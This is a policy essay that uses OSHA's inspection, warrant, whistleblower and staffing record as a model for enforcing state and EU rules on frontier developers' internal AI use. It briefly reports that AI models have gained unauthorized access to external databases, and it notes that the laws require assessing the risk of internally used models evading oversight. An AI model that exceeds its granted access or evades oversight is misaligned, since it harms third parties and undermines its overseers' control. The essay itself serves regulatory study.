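# Occupational Safety Enforcement as a Model for Policing AI Use Inside Frontier Developers

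## How OSHA enforces workplace safety, and what internal AI use is

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the United States agency that enforces the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It writes safety rules for most private workplaces, inspects workplaces for compliance, and proposes fines for violations. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have recently come under a few laws on how they use those models internally. Hardly anyone has experience enforcing these rules, but OSHA has spent half a century enforcing rules on similar conduct, which takes place on private premises where workers can see it and almost nobody else can. Its record is a natural place to look for what enforcement of the AI rules could achieve and how it might fail.

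The analogy is loose. OSHA says it has jurisdiction over about 7 million worksites, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. OSHA also protects employees, whereas the AI laws aim chiefly to prevent catastrophes that would harm people outside the company.

### One case, from complaint to correction

The inspections chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* gives the example of an employee who complains that one machine in a manufacturing plant could cause an amputation. OSHA's response depends first on what other work is waiting at the local area office.

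An unprogrammed OSHA inspection responds to a complaint, a referral from another agency or the press, an accident, or an imminent danger at a particular site. OSHA plans programmed inspections itself, choosing sites by neutral criteria such as industry or random selection. The planning chapter of its *Field Operations Manual* ranks imminent danger first, then deaths and catastrophes, then complaints and referrals, and programmed inspections last. Managers may depart from this order, for instance to reserve staff for a campaign on one hazard. OSHA carried out 34,625 inspections in fiscal year 2024, split almost evenly between unprogrammed (17,455) and programmed (17,170).

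If the hazard looks minor and the complainant agrees, OSHA may handle the complaint about the machine without a visit. It telephones the employer, describes the concern and sends the details by fax. The employer then has five working days to reply in writing with what it found and what it has done or will do. OSHA generally closes the matter if the reply is adequate and satisfies the complainant. If the machine had already killed a worker, the employer would have had to report the death to OSHA within 8 hours. For a work-related amputation, loss of an eye or inpatient hospitalization, the deadline is 24 hours.

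Once the office decides to inspect a site, the inspector looks up its history, the process it runs and the standards likely to apply, and then normally arrives unannounced. The Act prohibits unauthorized advance notice because employers can quickly change or disguise many of the conditions it regulates. An area director may approve advance notice in some cases, such as when the visit needs special preparation, but the notice may not exceed 24 hours except in cases of imminent danger or other unusual circumstances.

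On arrival, the inspector shows credentials and holds an opening conference to explain why OSHA chose the site and what the inspection will cover. The employer picks someone to accompany the inspector on the walk-around, and the employees' representative, if they have one, also has the right to come. During the walk-around, the inspector looks at the machine, reads the injury records and talks privately with a reasonable number of employees.

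An inspection that starts with a complaint is usually narrow. OSHA tells its inspectors to inspect only the machine in the complaint unless the agency has other information. They may widen the inspection based on interviews, records or hazards in plain view, but not on the injury log alone. They must keep trade secrets confidential, but they may not sign a company's release or waiver, including forms about trade secrets. This ban would matter a good deal at a company that asks every visitor to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

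After a closing conference, OSHA may issue a citation, a written finding that describes the violation, proposes a penalty and sets a date for correction. The proposed penalty depends on the class of violation, such as serious, willful or repeated. An employer who fixes the problem during the inspection earns credit for good faith but still receives the citation. OSHA must issue the citation within six months of the violation, even if nobody discovers it until later. This limit rarely matters for a missing machine guard, because the violation continues until someone fits one, but it would matter for a brief lapse inside a computer system that was discovered a year later.

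The employer can accept the citation, settle with the area director at an informal conference, or contest the citation or the penalty within 15 working days. A contested case goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a three-member body independent of OSHA, where an administrative law judge hears it first. The judge's ruling becomes final unless the Commission takes up the case. A citation that nobody contests or settles automatically becomes a final order.

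This last stage has recently worked badly. The Commission cannot decide cases without two of its three members. When the Senate confirmed Jonathan Snare in October 2025, it had had no members since April, according to the National Law Review's *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC* (2025). In late November it was still one member short of the two it needs, and Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025) put the number of stalled cases at 30 or more. While a contest is pending, inspectors who return to the plant leave the contested conditions out of the inspection unless these may pose an imminent danger.

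The goal of OSHA enforcement is abatement, the correction of the hazard. Inspectors sometimes return to check, and OSHA gives these follow-up visits priority over every programmed inspection. An employer who has not corrected the hazard faces a further violation for failure to abate.

### Getting through the door

The case above assumed that the employer let the inspector in, as most do. An employer may refuse. The inspector must then leave and report the refusal, and the agency's lawyers can seek a warrant. Letting the inspector in but withholding essential records or private interviews can also count as a refusal.

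This right comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). On September 11, 1975, an OSHA inspector went to an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Bill Barlow, who ran it, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant and, because the inspector had none, turned him away. When the agency returned with a court order in January 1976, Barlow refused again and went to court himself. The text of the Act allowed inspectors to enter without a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to three, that this part of the Act violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

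The victory was limited because the Court made the warrant easy to get. OSHA can get one without evidence of a violation at the site, by showing that it chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how employees are spread across industries in an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of it. OSHA can also apply without telling the employer, so the inspectors' return can still be a surprise. Justice Stevens dissented. He thought that routine inspections needed no warrant, and that if they did, the Constitution would require probable cause.

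The Court also left room for warrantless inspection of industries with a long tradition of close government supervision, such as liquor and firearms. Three years later, in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it upheld warrantless inspections under the mine safety statute, so Congress can sometimes authorize inspections without a warrant. AI development has no such tradition, so an inspector sent to a frontier developer would at first probably need consent or a warrant, as the inspector in *Barlow's* did. A warrant should not be hard to get, because it can rest on a neutral inspection plan, and a plan for five companies can schedule each one every quarter.

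OSHA had also claimed that its inspectors could look through company records well beyond those the Act requires employers to keep, without a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that claim and added that a warrant's scope needs particular care when documents are involved. A factory inspector mostly looks at physical things, but nearly everything worth inspecting at an AI company is a record, such as a log, a test result or a list of permissions, so the argument over scope would take up much more of the case. Employees are still free to report what they see at work, and the government can use what they report without a warrant.

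### Standards, the general duty and the states

An inspector can cite a plant on two grounds. The first is violating a standard, which is a specific rule such as an exposure limit for a chemical, a required guard, or a procedure for cutting the power before maintenance. If a standard covers a machine, the inspector checks the machine against it. Where no standard applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has to prove more in each case under this clause than under a standard.

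Whether a state or federal agency inspects a private employer depends on the state. According to PolicyRisk's legal summary *Occupational Safety and Health Act*, 22 states and territories run OSHA-approved programs that cover private employers. Each program must be at least as effective as the federal one and may be stricter. In these places the state agency inspects private employers, while federal OSHA supervises the program and can withdraw its approval. California's program is known as Cal/OSHA. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a state agency is already responsible for inspecting them for ordinary workplace hazards. The American laws on internal AI use are also state laws.

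### What internal deployment is

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it in almost the same words. The definition excludes systems that are still being built. An internally deployed system is already doing valuable work, but not for customers.

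A researcher at a frontier developer might want a cheaper way to train the next model and give the job to an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it take actions. The agent reads the company's private code, changes it and launches a training run, the long computation that produces or adjusts a model. When the run ends, the agent reads the results, revises the code and starts another run. The company may never sell this agent or even mention it. This is close to current practice. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal, with people still setting the research priorities.

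The agent in the example differs from the chatbot that the same company sells, even if both run on the same model. Developers train their public products to refuse harmful requests and add filters to them. For internal work, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to other systems. The agent also has permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as writing to experimental code and starting training runs. A safety test of the public product is therefore weak evidence of how safe the internal agent is.

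Stix and colleagues argue that developers will use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Their argument rests on incentives. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labor these companies employ, so a system that can do part of their work is very valuable to its owner, and selling access to it would help competitors catch up. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public information about what companies actually deploy internally. This makes their prediction hard to check, and the lack of information is also one of their complaints.

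### Why regulators do not see it

A regulator can learn about a product on sale even if its maker doesn't cooperate. The launch makes its existence public, and then users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it, and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. Outsiders know about the agent in the example only what the company chooses to disclose or must disclose by law.

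They also describe a circular problem that this creates for enforcement. An agency normally establishes that a company falls under its rules and then demands information. For an internal system, the agency cannot yet demand the facts it needs to establish this (how much computation went into the system, what it can do, and what the company uses it for). A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has this problem. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but officials would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask about. Its ban on deployment by companies that do not comply would apply only once a system left the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and nobody would find out unless a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually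 released the system.

It is also harder to decide when to check an internal system, because it can change every day, while a public product has an obvious time for a check at each release. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) and connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be able to do things that the January assessment did not cover, although no single change looked large enough to report.

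Internal deployment does give off some signals. In reviewing the year since California passed its law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models have gained unauthorized access to external databases. A database's owner can notice a break-in wherever the model was running. But that signal arrives after the harm, and it reveals much more about the victim's system than about the developer's. OSHA is in the same position when it first learns of a machine from an amputation report.

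### The laws that reach internal use

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first, and Singer and colleagues say it inspired the other two, which they describe as similar. The European Union instead covers internal use through the AI Act and a Code of Practice, which sets out how companies that sign it can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

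| Law | What it requires for internal use | Enforcement and dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published framework covering catastrophic risk from internal use; a review of risk assessments before "extensive" internal use; confidential quarterly summaries to the state; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Signed September 2025, in force since January 1, 2026 |
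| New York RAISE Act | Nearly identical duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state, renewed every two years | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services takes registrations. Signed December 2025, in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency, safety-framework and incident-reporting duties of the same family as SB 53 | Enacted by October 2026 |
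| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | For models with systemic risk: a safety framework, risk assessment over the model's whole life, and reports of serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office. Model duties since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |

Two of these laws have changed since they passed. New York finalized its text in the spring of 2026, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the starting date shown in the table. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

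The California and New York texts are the most explicit about internal use. Both require a large developer to explain how it assesses the risk that a model used internally might get around the company's oversight. Both also shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither defines "extensive" internal use. The agent in the example might qualify when ten people rely on it, or when it has launched its hundredth training run, and for now the developer decides first. California also protects certain employees who report concerns, but Kwon and Casper did not find such a provision in New York's act.

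Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal AI use depends on interpretation. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use". According to one of the Act's recitals, a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal systems in operation would fall under the Act this way, and that the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not cover commercial model development, though they call the key boundaries untested. Even on their reading, a company owes the detailed model reports only when it places a model on the market. For a purely internal system, regulators would mostly see a high-level description of the company's procedures.

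Accounts differ on how much checking these laws allow. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own risk management and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper, who reviewed the text a few months after it was signed, found no independent verification mechanism in it or in New York's law. The state receives a quarterly summary without the test results or logs behind it. The two descriptions may be compatible, since California is still deciding how to carry out the law. As written, though, the summary closely resembles an employer's written reply to a telephoned complaint, except that no complainant has to be satisfied with it and no inspector is available if it seems inadequate.

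An AI regulator with inspectors would not have to copy OSHA in everything. OSHA covers millions of worksites, so it has to rank its triggers, settle minor complaints by letter and pick most programmed visits from lists. A regulator with five or ten companies to watch could visit them all. But OSHA also uses unannounced entry, private interviews, mandatory injury reports and information from employees because it cannot see what happens inside a plant from outside, and an AI regulator would have the same problem with developers. Many of OSHA's weaknesses could come from either the number of worksites or the difficulty of seeing inside them. When a hazard goes unnoticed for years, the agency may have had too few inspectors, or it may have had no way of knowing that there was anything to look for. More inspectors per company would solve the first problem but might do little for the second. Anyone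 applying OSHA's record to AI developers therefore first needs to know which of its features come from having millions of workplaces and which from policing conduct that outsiders cannot see.

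## Five readings of OSHA's record for AI developers

OSHA's record could support at least five different recommendations on internal AI use, from expecting little of enforcement to stationing government staff inside each company. Searches found no author who develops the OSHA comparison at length. Writers on frontier AI more often draw comparisons with nuclear plants, banks and drug makers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), mentions OSHA's statute in passing as one of the federal laws that protect particular kinds of whistleblower.

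The five arguments are therefore reconstructions, each as strong as its premises allow. The authors cited support individual premises, and most were not writing about OSHA.

### Rules on hidden conduct go largely unenforced

A pessimist would argue that an agency can enforce a rule only against violations it finds out about, and that OSHA misses most violations of its rules despite its powers of inspection. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on governing the most capable models, makes the first point about all administrative enforcement and adds that regulators may need powers to demand information, investigate sites and require audits. If internal AI use is also harder to see than a factory floor, a regulator with OSHA's powers would catch even less at an AI developer, and its rules would bind only companies that chose to follow them.

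AI use is probably harder to see than physical workplace hazards. A missing machine guard is visible to anyone who walks past, but an AI agent with permissions it should not have looks like any other program on the company's servers, so an inspector on site might not know what to look at. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may have no clear boundaries, because it can call on other AI systems, alter the code they depend on and launch training runs that change how later systems behave. They argue that no single check, such as filtering inputs, reviewing outputs or auditing occasionally, captures the combined risk.

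Kwon and Casper also see limits to the usual substitutes for inspection. An incident report describes a failure but not the ordinary operations that led up to it. A whistleblower has to notice the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career.

They do not conclude that enforcement is hopeless. Their proposed remedies include auditable records of system changes, periodic access for inspectors, fines scaled to revenue, and a ban on releasing products until the company's internal use complies. But they concede that penalties require detection, so the original problem remains.

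The pessimist's argument is weakest in its step from OSHA to AI. If OSHA misses violations mostly because inspectors never visit, its record predicts little about a regulator with only a handful of developers to inspect. Companies may also obey a rule the state rarely enforces, because their lawyers advise it or their staff expect it.

### OSHA has millions of workplaces, and an AI regulator would have a handful

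A more hopeful reading is that OSHA's tools work where inspectors use them, but the agency cannot use them often enough across 7 million worksites. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. With fifty inspectors, OSHA would have one for every 140,000 worksites, while an AI regulator overseeing five developers would have ten for each. On this reading, an AI regulator with the same legal powers should do far better than OSHA.

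Ball and Ramakrishnan's main proposal, that frontier AI rules should apply to companies rather than to models, would make this easier. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but they expect such tricks to be obvious in so small an industry. A spending test would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because the regulator could establish that the rules cover a company without first knowing what it runs internally. Rules for companies would also cover risks that rules for models miss, such as a developer guarding a dangerous algorithm carelessly or failing to vet employees who could sabotage its safety systems.

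The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the small number of frontier labs. It reviews a framework built around mandatory government evaluation of models before release. The institute suggests that, with roughly five labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. But under that framework a developer may release its model if the evaluator, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), misses its deadline. The requirement therefore works only if CAISI has the capacity to meet its deadlines, and an understaffed agency can fall behind even with five companies to evaluate.

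A small industry also has few outsiders who understand it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on what older technologies can teach AI lawmakers, describes this problem on American steamboats. In 1838, Congress told district judges to appoint inspectors who knew about steamboats but had no financial interest in making them. People with that knowledge had a strong incentive to acquire such an interest, so qualified candidates were scarce, and some appointees had questionable credentials. The note suggests that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules may prove too weak for AI because expertise is concentrated. More inspectors per company would help only if the regulator could find people who were both competent and independent.

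### The broad duty and the protected employee carry over

OSHA's general duty clause and whistleblower protections may be worth copying even if its inspections are not. A standard describes the technology that existed when it was written, and AI changes faster than agencies write standards. The general duty clause covers recognized hazards that no standard mentions, and employees are often the first to see a new hazard. Lawmakers should give AI developers a similarly broad duty and protect employees who report breaches of it, because both measures would still work when the detailed rules were out of date.

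Rules written for one kind of machine can work badly when applied to later ones. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person on foot with a red flag to precede every self-propelled road vehicle and limited these vehicles to four miles per hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam traction engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but the law also applied to the one-ton motor cars that followed. Parliament did not repeal the flag requirement until 1896.

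AI rules can become outdated much faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. According to the same note, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7, released by early 2025, with slightly fewer operations and for a few tens of millions of dollars. Within months, the bill would therefore have failed to cover one of the leading models of its day.

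Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, also reject fixed rules as unrealistic for AI. They consider AI too varied for such rules, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025). But they favor management-based regulation, which requires a company to find and control its own risks. OSHA's process safety management rules for chemical plants are an example. Unlike a general duty, which requires a result and leaves the method to the company, management-based rules require the company to analyze its risks, so an inspector can cite a company that never did the analysis even if nothing has gone wrong.

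The case for protecting employees has more direct support. Kwon and Casper say that people inside the company may be the only reliable source of information about violations. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls stronger protections and rewards for whistleblowers a large step toward feasible enforcement. The proposal would also stop companies from using nondisparagement agreements, or threats to an employee's vested financial benefits, to silence criticism about risk. LawAI explains that no federal statute currently protects private-sector whistleblowers by default. Some are protected by state law or by federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who file complaints with OSHA.

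Broad duties have a poor early history, however. The Steamboat Act of 1838 required inspectors to check that boilers were safe and that boats carried "suitable" lifeboats, without defining either term. Inspectors applied different standards, and serious accidents continued. In 1852, Congress listed the permitted boiler materials and prescribed a pressure test.

Another difficulty is that OSHA's clause covers only "recognized" hazards. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only once a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A duty with OSHA's limit could have the same effect unless the law also requires developers to look for hazards.

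### AI developers need a standing presence

OSHA's inspectors make short visits. This works if the hazard changes little between visits and an outsider can understand it in a few days. An internal AI system may change daily and take months to understand, and the harm it causes may be too large to correct afterward. Governments have sometimes stationed inspectors permanently at sites this complex and dangerous. On this reading, AI policy should start from those regimes, and adding inspectors to an agency built around visits would not be enough.

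Nuclear power is the usual example. Kwon and Casper contrast secretive internal AI use with the operation of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and have real-time access to monitoring data. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* presents these resident inspectors as a way to combine technical competence with independence, because they have offices at the plant but report to administrators elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options from simple disclosure to strict, nuclear-style oversight, but don't endorse any of them.

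Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison of banks and drug makers is more useful here. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a bank's product can quickly become dangerous if the bank's own processes fail. They think AI developers resemble banks, because an AI system's safety depends on the company's ongoing practices. If so, one-time approval is not enough, and a regulator needs to watch the company continuously.

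Stix and colleagues reviewed safety-critical industries and concentrated on those most similar to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread, especially biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. Recurring features included risk evaluations, disclosure of safety-critical information to selected recipients, and limits on who inside an organization may use the dangerous material. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, searched across all federal agencies and identified the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the office that regulates commercial spaceflight, among others. These works supply alternatives to OSHA, but showing that OSHA is the wrong template would also require evidence that inspectors with a standing presence find things that visiting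 inspectors miss.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most detailed plan for a standing presence, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The federal law it proposes would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects a handful of companies to meet these criteria. The rules would apply to internal use as well as to public products.

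Each developer would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards, and government staff would examine the company from the outset. One group would test the models, and a dedicated team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks, would examine the company's safety practices. ARI wants both because each can find problems the other misses, such as a model that has passed a danger threshold while the company has not responded, which a test can show, or a company that never ran its tests, which an examination can show.

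The examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would also require confidential quarterly filings on how far AI has taken over the developer's research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of results that humans review. The developer would have to report any material change within four business days.

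In an emergency, senior officials could order a developer to stop development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The blueprint keeps parts of OSHA's system. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly, the law would protect whistleblowers, and an incident report or a whistleblower could trigger an extra examination. ARI also expects the workload to outgrow the government's staff as the number of developers, fine-tuned models, agents and types of risk grows. It thinks the government would have too few staff, rather than staff who lack the skills. Even a handful of companies could require more examinations than the government can carry out, so having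 few developers would not necessarily solve OSHA's problem.

Permanent inspectors may also grow too close to the companies they watch. The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 brought continuous federal inspection to meatpacking plants, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* reports lasting concern that the packers would capture their inspectors. ARI would rotate its examination teams and restrict staff moves between those teams and the developers.

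### Cooperation and private auditing achieve more than policing

A developer understands its systems better than any outside official will, so safety depends heavily on what the company looks for and whom it tells. The threat of a fine gives the company a reason to look for fewer problems and disclose less about them. If the fine is also small relative to the company's income, the government gets less candid reporting and little deterrence in return. The government would do better to help companies build their own controls, have qualified private auditors check those controls, and punish only companies that deceive the auditors.

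OSHA's leaders have sometimes favored this approach. According to Boyd (2023), Auchter, who ran the agency under President Reagan, wanted it to be friendly to business and help companies regulate themselves. Boyd writes that Auchter also wanted to weaken health and safety laws he considered onerous, so cooperation under him was partly a way to regulate less.

A serious case for cooperation in AI need not rest on trust. Lawfare has published an argument for a self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry polices its own members, with statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. According to the argument, competition pushes each lab to sacrifice some safety to keep up, while antitrust law makes it risky for labs to agree to slow down together. A compulsory body would give them a lawful way to coordinate. Coglianese and Crum's management-based approach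 likewise leaves much of the method to the company but is still regulation.

Stix and colleagues suggest that the government might offer companies access to energy and help with security in return for information about their internal systems. Developers need both, so the offer might produce more disclosure than a fine would. It would be less effective with a company that already had enough of both or had something to hide.

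ARI gives private auditors a much smaller role. It sees no healthy market for them today, so the government would do all the examinations at first. Once an official certified that enough accredited auditors existed, each developer would face both a government examination and one by an auditor of its choice. In the last phase, the developer would choose one auditor and the government would assign another. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one client. The government would still carry out a share of the examinations, and only the government could decide whether a framework was good enough or impose penalties. But ARI accepts part of the argument about candor, so no developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure.

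### The facts in dispute

These views overlap, as ARI's mixture of standing examiners, whistleblowers and later private auditors shows. The disagreements that evidence could help settle concern five points:

1. Inspection capacity. OSHA may miss violations mainly because it has too few inspectors, or because inspections do not reveal them. Only in the first case would a small number of developers make the same tools much more effective.
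2. Employee complaints. Relying on insiders makes sense if workers report serious hazards before the harm occurs, and if the law protects them well enough that others follow. If they mostly stay silent or report minor matters, the pessimist's case is stronger.
3. The general duty. A broad duty can make up for missing standards only if OSHA can enforce it against new hazards, preferably before anyone dies. The burden of proving that a hazard was "recognized" might prevent this.
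4. Technical complexity. Visiting inspectors may be able to judge a complex plant if the company has to document its own risks. If they cannot, the question is whether resident inspectors or private auditors do better.
5. Sanctions. Small fines may be enough when publicity and orders to correct the hazard come with them, or large companies may treat them as a cost of business. The case for cooperation also requires that companies in cooperative programs become safer, and not merely that safe companies join.

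## How many inspectors, and for how many places

OSHA is short of inspectors, and the shortage has grown quickly since 2024. The Labor Department's Inspector General counted 846 federal inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Barab (2026), who writes about workplace safety, calls the second figure a historic low.

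The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labor unions, has an even lower count. The 2026 edition of its annual report, *Death on the Job*, lists 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The two federal counts are probably compatible, because the Inspector General's June figure comes from partway through a decline. OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors between September 2024 and September 2025, according to agency data reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). If OSHA had about 800 inspectors in September 2024, it had about 620 a year later.

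Bloomberg Law attributes the losses to attrition and a hiring freeze that began in January 2023, under President Biden. The AFL-CIO blames the Trump administration for pushing staff out. A smaller budget does not explain the losses so far. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* shows that Congress gave federal enforcement $243 million in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. Over the same period, enforcement staff, which includes people who are not inspectors, fell from 1,271 full-time equivalents to 1,176.

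David Keeling, who heads OSHA, said in February 2026 that he wanted to start filling 180 vacant inspector posts despite the freeze. But the budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut 104 enforcement positions, 65 through attrition and 39 by moving them to helping employers comply.

Fewer inspectors have meant fewer inspections, and OSHA expects the decline to continue:

| Fiscal year | Federal inspections | Of these, programmed | All OSHA staff (full-time equivalents) |
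|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 34,221 | 15,844 | 2,069 |
| 2024 | 34,625 | 17,170 | 1,962 |
| 2025 | 30,273 | 13,962 | 1,810 |
| 2026 (plan) | 20,855 | no figure | 1,639 |
| 2027 (request) | 22,040 | about 4,400 to 6,600 | 1,550 |

OSHA plans fewer inspections for 2026 than the 21,710 it carried out in fiscal 2020, during the pandemic. Lawyers disagree about how far enforcement has dropped. A group of Democratic senators complained that inspections between April and September 2025 were 20 percent below the same months of 2024, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Seyfarth Shaw's *Report From Day 1 Of The 2026 ABA OSH Law Conference* (2026) notes that some panelists said companies had not noticed any slowdown. OSHA's annual figures do show a 13 percent fall in inspections in 2025.

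The cuts fall hardest on programmed inspections and health inspections. Programmed inspections rank last in OSHA's order of priority, so OSHA drops them first when it is short of staff. It expects their share of all inspections to fall from 46 percent in 2025 to between 20 and 30 percent in 2027. Health inspections deal with hazards such as chemical exposure and often require measurements. OSHA did 5,026 of them in 2025 and planned 2,086 for 2026, a cut of 58 percent, compared with 26 percent for safety inspections. An AI regulator that lost staff in the same way would probably keep answering incident reports and give up the slow technical reviews that nobody had asked for.

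### Where the 191 years comes from

In the best-known statistic about OSHA's capacity, the AFL-CIO estimates that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years. In the same report, it puts the number of workplaces under the Act at 12 million. At the 2025 rate of 30,273 inspections a year, visiting them all would take almost 400 years, so the AFL-CIO must have used a smaller number of workplaces for its estimate.

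*It Now Takes 159 Years on Average for OSHA to Inspect Each Workplace*, an older chart from the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats, suggests how the 191-year estimate was calculated. The chart uses figures from the AFL-CIO's 2017 report and counts only workplaces within federal OSHA's jurisdiction, which leaves out those that state programs inspect. Multiplying 191 years by 30,273 federal inspections a year gives about 5.8 million workplaces, roughly half of the 12 million, which is consistent with leaving out the state-inspected workplaces. The estimate is therefore the number of workplaces under federal jurisdiction divided by the number of federal inspections in a year. With the 20,855 inspections planned for 2026, the same calculation would give about 277 years.

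The AFL-CIO is an interested party because it represents workers and campaigns for stronger enforcement. It has published this estimate for decades, and the figure was 84 years in 1991. The arithmetic is sound, but hardly any workplace matches the average. About half of OSHA's inspections take place in construction, and others go to industries with known hazards, so a roofing contractor can expect a visit much sooner than an accountant's office. The estimate also omits state inspections. The states expected to carry out 38,642 in fiscal 2026, nearly twice the federal number.

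Even the number of workplaces is uncertain. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* gives about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or one for every 4,300. The AFL-CIO's newer figures are 1,651 inspectors and 12 million workplaces, or one for every 7,300. On either count, the typical employer can reasonably expect no inspection this year.

### What an inspection achieves

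Low coverage matters only if inspections prevent injuries. This is hard to test by comparing inspected workplaces with others, because OSHA tends to inspect places where people get hurt. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous from the start, and those that have just had an unusually bad year will often improve without a visit. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that such comparisons can be highly inaccurate, even when they match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences.

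Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided the problem by using inspections that Cal/OSHA had assigned at random. They compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, published under the same title, they measured how each group changed over time, so a difference that existed before the inspections would not count as an effect.

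Levine (2012) gave the results in testimony to a House committee. The inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries than the control group and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, so their average injury must have cost about a fifth less. The study found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival, but with about 800 workplaces, it could have missed a small one.

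Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found a similar effect for federal OSHA in a program that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9 percent reduction. They then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have visited instead. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they urged OSHA to adopt such methods.

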